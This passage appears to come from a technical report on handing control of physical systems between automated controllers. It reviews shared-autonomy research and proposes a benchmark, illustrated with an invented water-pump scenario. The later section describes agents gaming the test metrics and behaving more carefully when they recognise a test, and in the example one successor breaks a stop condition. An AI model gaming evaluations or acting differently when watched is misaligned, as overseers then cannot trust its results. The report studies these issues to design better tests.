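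In the feeding study, the method oriented the fork and moved towards all the bites while the goal was still uncertain. Users preferred it to the system that waited, and finished faster with less joystick input. In a simpler grasping task they were also faster, but showed no clear preference. When people wrapped gifts alongside a robot, they spent less time idle and less time colliding with it, but results for total time were mixed.

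To keep the calculation manageable, the method assumes that the goal will soon become clear, so it assigns no value to actions that would help reveal it. This assumption is reasonable while the user is moving a joystick. After a handover, the predecessor may be gone, and the successor may need to ask someone or try a small, reversible experiment.

Scoring each action against every goal is also safer than averaging two controllers' commands, as the example of the two swerving drivers showed. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, proposes predicting the paths of the person, the machine and everything around them together, then choosing the most likely combination. He imagines a driver who looks up from a phone, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel toward oncoming traffic. A car that yields to anyone who grabs the wheel would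 follow the command, but Trautman's method would ignore it because none of the plausible paths it predicts goes that way. This is a thought experiment, but it shows that a controller should sometimes delay or refuse a handover.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the user's command stand unless it is clearly bad. Their "copilot" estimates the value Q of each available action. An action is good enough if

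Q(a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − α)·(Q_max − Q_min),

where Q_min and Q_max are the values of the worst and best actions, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the copilot tolerates. Of the actions that pass, it takes the one most similar to the user's. If the worst action is worth 0, the best 100 and the user's 50, then an α of 0.6 sets the bar at 40 and the user's action goes ahead. An α of 0.3 sets it at 70, and the copilot substitutes the most similar action worth at least that much.

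They tested this in a game in which a spacecraft has to land at a site the copilot cannot see.

| Simulated pilot | Landed successfully | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with slow reactions, alone | 15% | 75% |
| Copilot alone | 3% | 16% |
| Both together | 29% | 19% |

Twelve people then each attempted 30 landings alone and 30 with the copilot. All 12 landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot. These teams also landed successfully more often than the copilot did alone, but they crashed more often. Some people thought the copilot stabilised the craft too aggressively, which slowed the descent.

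The researchers had to decide what it meant when a person pressed nothing. They treated it as permission for the copilot to choose the best action, and added a separate key for people who deliberately wanted no thrust. A control left idle by a predecessor is just as ambiguous, so a handover note should say whether it was left idle on purpose.

A successor could apply Reddy and colleagues' rule to its predecessor's plan instead of the user's command. It would then follow the plan unless it was much worse than the best alternative. This depends on good value estimates and on training with varied predecessors. A copilot trained with the slow pilot never landed successfully with a second pilot, who only signalled the direction of the site. A copilot trained with that second pilot succeeded 46% of the time.

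### Inferring aims from the state left behind

When a predecessor leaves no note and gives no further commands, the state of the system may still contain clues to what the predecessor wanted. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to use these clues. For example, if people have been living in a room for some time and a fragile vase in their way is still intact, they have probably been avoiding it.

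For each set of aims the predecessor might have had, the method adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the present state:

P(state | aims) = Σ P(history | aims).

The present state is evidence for aims that would have made it likely. Suppose people have been walking past a vase for an hour. The vase had a 95% chance of surviving if they care about it, and a 10% chance if they don't. If an agent starts out thinking they are as likely to care as not, finding the vase intact raises the probability that they care to 90%. If they have been walking past for only a minute, and the chances of survival are 99% and 90%, the probability rises only to 52%. The agent therefore needs to know how long its predecessor was in control.

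Shah and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated worlds, where the agent knew how its surroundings worked. A successor in a real system may lack that knowledge and mistake an accident for a choice. At Nogales, an agent that assumed someone had chosen the lever's position might have left the fuel off. This inference is a good reason to leave an unexplained backup alone, but not to keep a setting that is causing harm.

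### Using AI systems to stand in for people

An agent should also learn to give control back. Critch and Krueger define safe shutdown as a state from which a human controller can proceed safely, and they suggest testing that definition by having another system take over. Using people in every training run would be slow and expensive, so they propose using other AI systems as stand-ins, ideally a varied group. Researchers could then check whether one handover method works across many simulated tasks.

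Under the proposal, a trainer can measure how well an agent follows the vague instruction to "leave things safe". After the agent hands over, several stand-ins each continue from a copy of the state it left, and the agent's reward depends on how many avoid harm.

But a state safe for a fast program may not be safe for a person. The earlier broom example leaves plenty of time for a program that responds in 0.1 seconds, but not for a person who needs 1.5 seconds. Trainers could give the stand-ins human weaknesses, such as a delay before the first action, occasional wrong commands like the ones Reddy and colleagues' simulated pilots gave, and no access to data that a person would not have time to read. Drivers took more than half a minute to steer steadily again after taking over, so some stand-ins should stay clumsy for at least that long. People would still need to check the final system.

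Critch and Krueger also warn that success in simple cases could create a false sense of security. A method for handing over a car to one driver might not work for handing over an air traffic control system to several controllers, who would also have to coordinate.

### A proposed test

Existing benchmarks cover parts of the problem. SREGym and SRE-Marathon inject faults into running services, while HSC-Bench and *The Handoff Tax* test how one model continues another's work when nothing changes in the meantime. This report proposes the test below to combine both approaches. The numbers in its example are invented.

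The tester runs a simulation under its original controller and saves complete copies of it at chosen moments, some calm and some in the middle of an action. From each copy, the tester starts six runs: one with the successor, one with the original controller still in charge, and one each with zero output, hold, continue and a prepared fallback. The continue run keeps to the plan in force at the handover, whereas the original controller can change its plan.

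All six runs must face the same outside events. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) describes how to save a simulation so that it restarts exactly, by recording the state of the simulator, the controller, the random-number generator and the position in the list of outside events. Testers can use matched runs to see what would have happened without the successor, which they cannot learn from a live outage. Matched runs also avoid the fixed order of the EXL-50U plasma comparison.

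The test should include cases where leaving the system alone is right, cases where stopping does harm, cases where the handover note is wrong, and cases where the original controller is at fault, so copying it is a mistake. It also needs many calm cases, where no intervention is needed. A successor that intervenes needlessly 5% of the time has a 36% chance of handling 20 calm cases without intervening, but only a 5% chance of handling 60.

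| Measure | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Harm before diagnosis | Harm from the handover until the successor correctly identifies the situation |
| Transient | How far the command jumps at the handover |
| Needless intervention | Changes that the tester can remove in a replay without making the result worse |
| Lost stop conditions | Forbidden actions taken while the condition still applied |
| State left behind | How well other controllers cope when they take over at the end |

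For example, suppose an agent takes over a pump that fills a town's water tank. The tank holds 200 cubic metres and is half full. The town uses 10 cubic metres a minute, which the pump matches, but demand will fall to 6 after 30 minutes. The tank's level sensor is stuck at 90, so the original controller has ignored it and matched the pump to the town's water meter. The tester has altered the note, falsely claiming that the sensor works and controls the pump. The note also contains a correct instruction not to open the drain, because a crew is working below it.

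The fallback switches the town to an emergency pipe that supplies at most 5 cubic metres a minute. Successor A believes the note, sees a reading below half, and raises the pump to 12. At minute 40 it notices the tank overflowing, realises the sensor is stuck, and opens the drain to bring the level back to half. Successor B leaves the pump alone for two minutes, then raises it to 12 for five minutes to see whether the reading moves. It does not, so B matches the pump to the meter.

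| One-hour run | Water spilled or not delivered (m³) | Of which before diagnosis | Jump in pump flow (m³ a minute) | Needless changes | Stop conditions broken | Water in tank at end (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero output | 380 | 380 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200, overflowing |
| Continue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Fallback | 180 | 180 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Original controller | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
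| Successor A | 120 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Successor B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 110 |

The defaults never diagnose anything, so all the harm they cause counts as harm before diagnosis. The last column gives the water level for simplicity, but a full test would hand each final state to several other controllers.

Successor A did worse than hold and put the crew at risk. Its final water level looks perfect, so averaging the columns would make its run look better than it was. A run that breaks a stop condition should therefore fail, whatever its other scores. Successor B's experiment was not a needless change, because without it B would have kept holding and the tank would have overflowed. But seven minutes of checking would be far too slow for a plasma, so we can't conclude from one case that B's approach is good in general.

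### Gaming, recognition and the real world

An agent can score well on any one of these measures without being good at taking over. An agent that never acts makes no needless interventions, and one that shuts everything down may leave the next controller an easy state. An agent could also guess at a diagnosis immediately, because the count of early harm stops once it gives one, so the tester should record wrong guesses too.

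A learned scorer adds another weakness, because its scores can be wrong. Lee and colleagues found that, early in training, their transition network learned to reach unfamiliar states that the proximity predictor had wrongly rated as good. They corrected this by adding the resulting failures to the predictor's training data. For the final test, letting the real controllers continue from each state is safer than having a network predict how they would do.

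Developers who know a test can also tailor an agent to it. Critch and Krueger make this point about models of human behaviour, comparing a developer who has the tester's models to a student who knows the exam questions in advance. An independent tester could keep some of the stand-in controllers and altered notes secret and replace them regularly.

An agent may behave more carefully if it recognises that it is being tested. One clue is an action that testers have inserted into the agent's history as if the agent had taken it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* studies this clue, and the proposed test avoids it by truthfully telling the agent that another controller came before it. Other clues would remain, such as a fault that always appears just after the handover. To make the test harder to recognise, testers could include many uneventful handovers and base some cases on records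 of real ones. They could also check whether the agent's behaviour changes when they add or remove an obvious sign of a simulation.

Even an agent that behaves the same everywhere may fail if the real system differs from the simulation, as happened during the shutdown in TCV discharge 87970. Testers should therefore simulate both the process and the equipment around it, including protection systems, and vary whatever they are unsure of, such as delays and sensor errors.

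Operators could next give the successor live data while the original controller stays in charge, and record what the successor would have done. This would show how quickly it understands a real situation and how often it would intervene needlessly, without putting anyone at risk. To learn how the system responds to the successor's commands, operators would have to hand over control, starting at a calm moment with the original controller ready to take it back.
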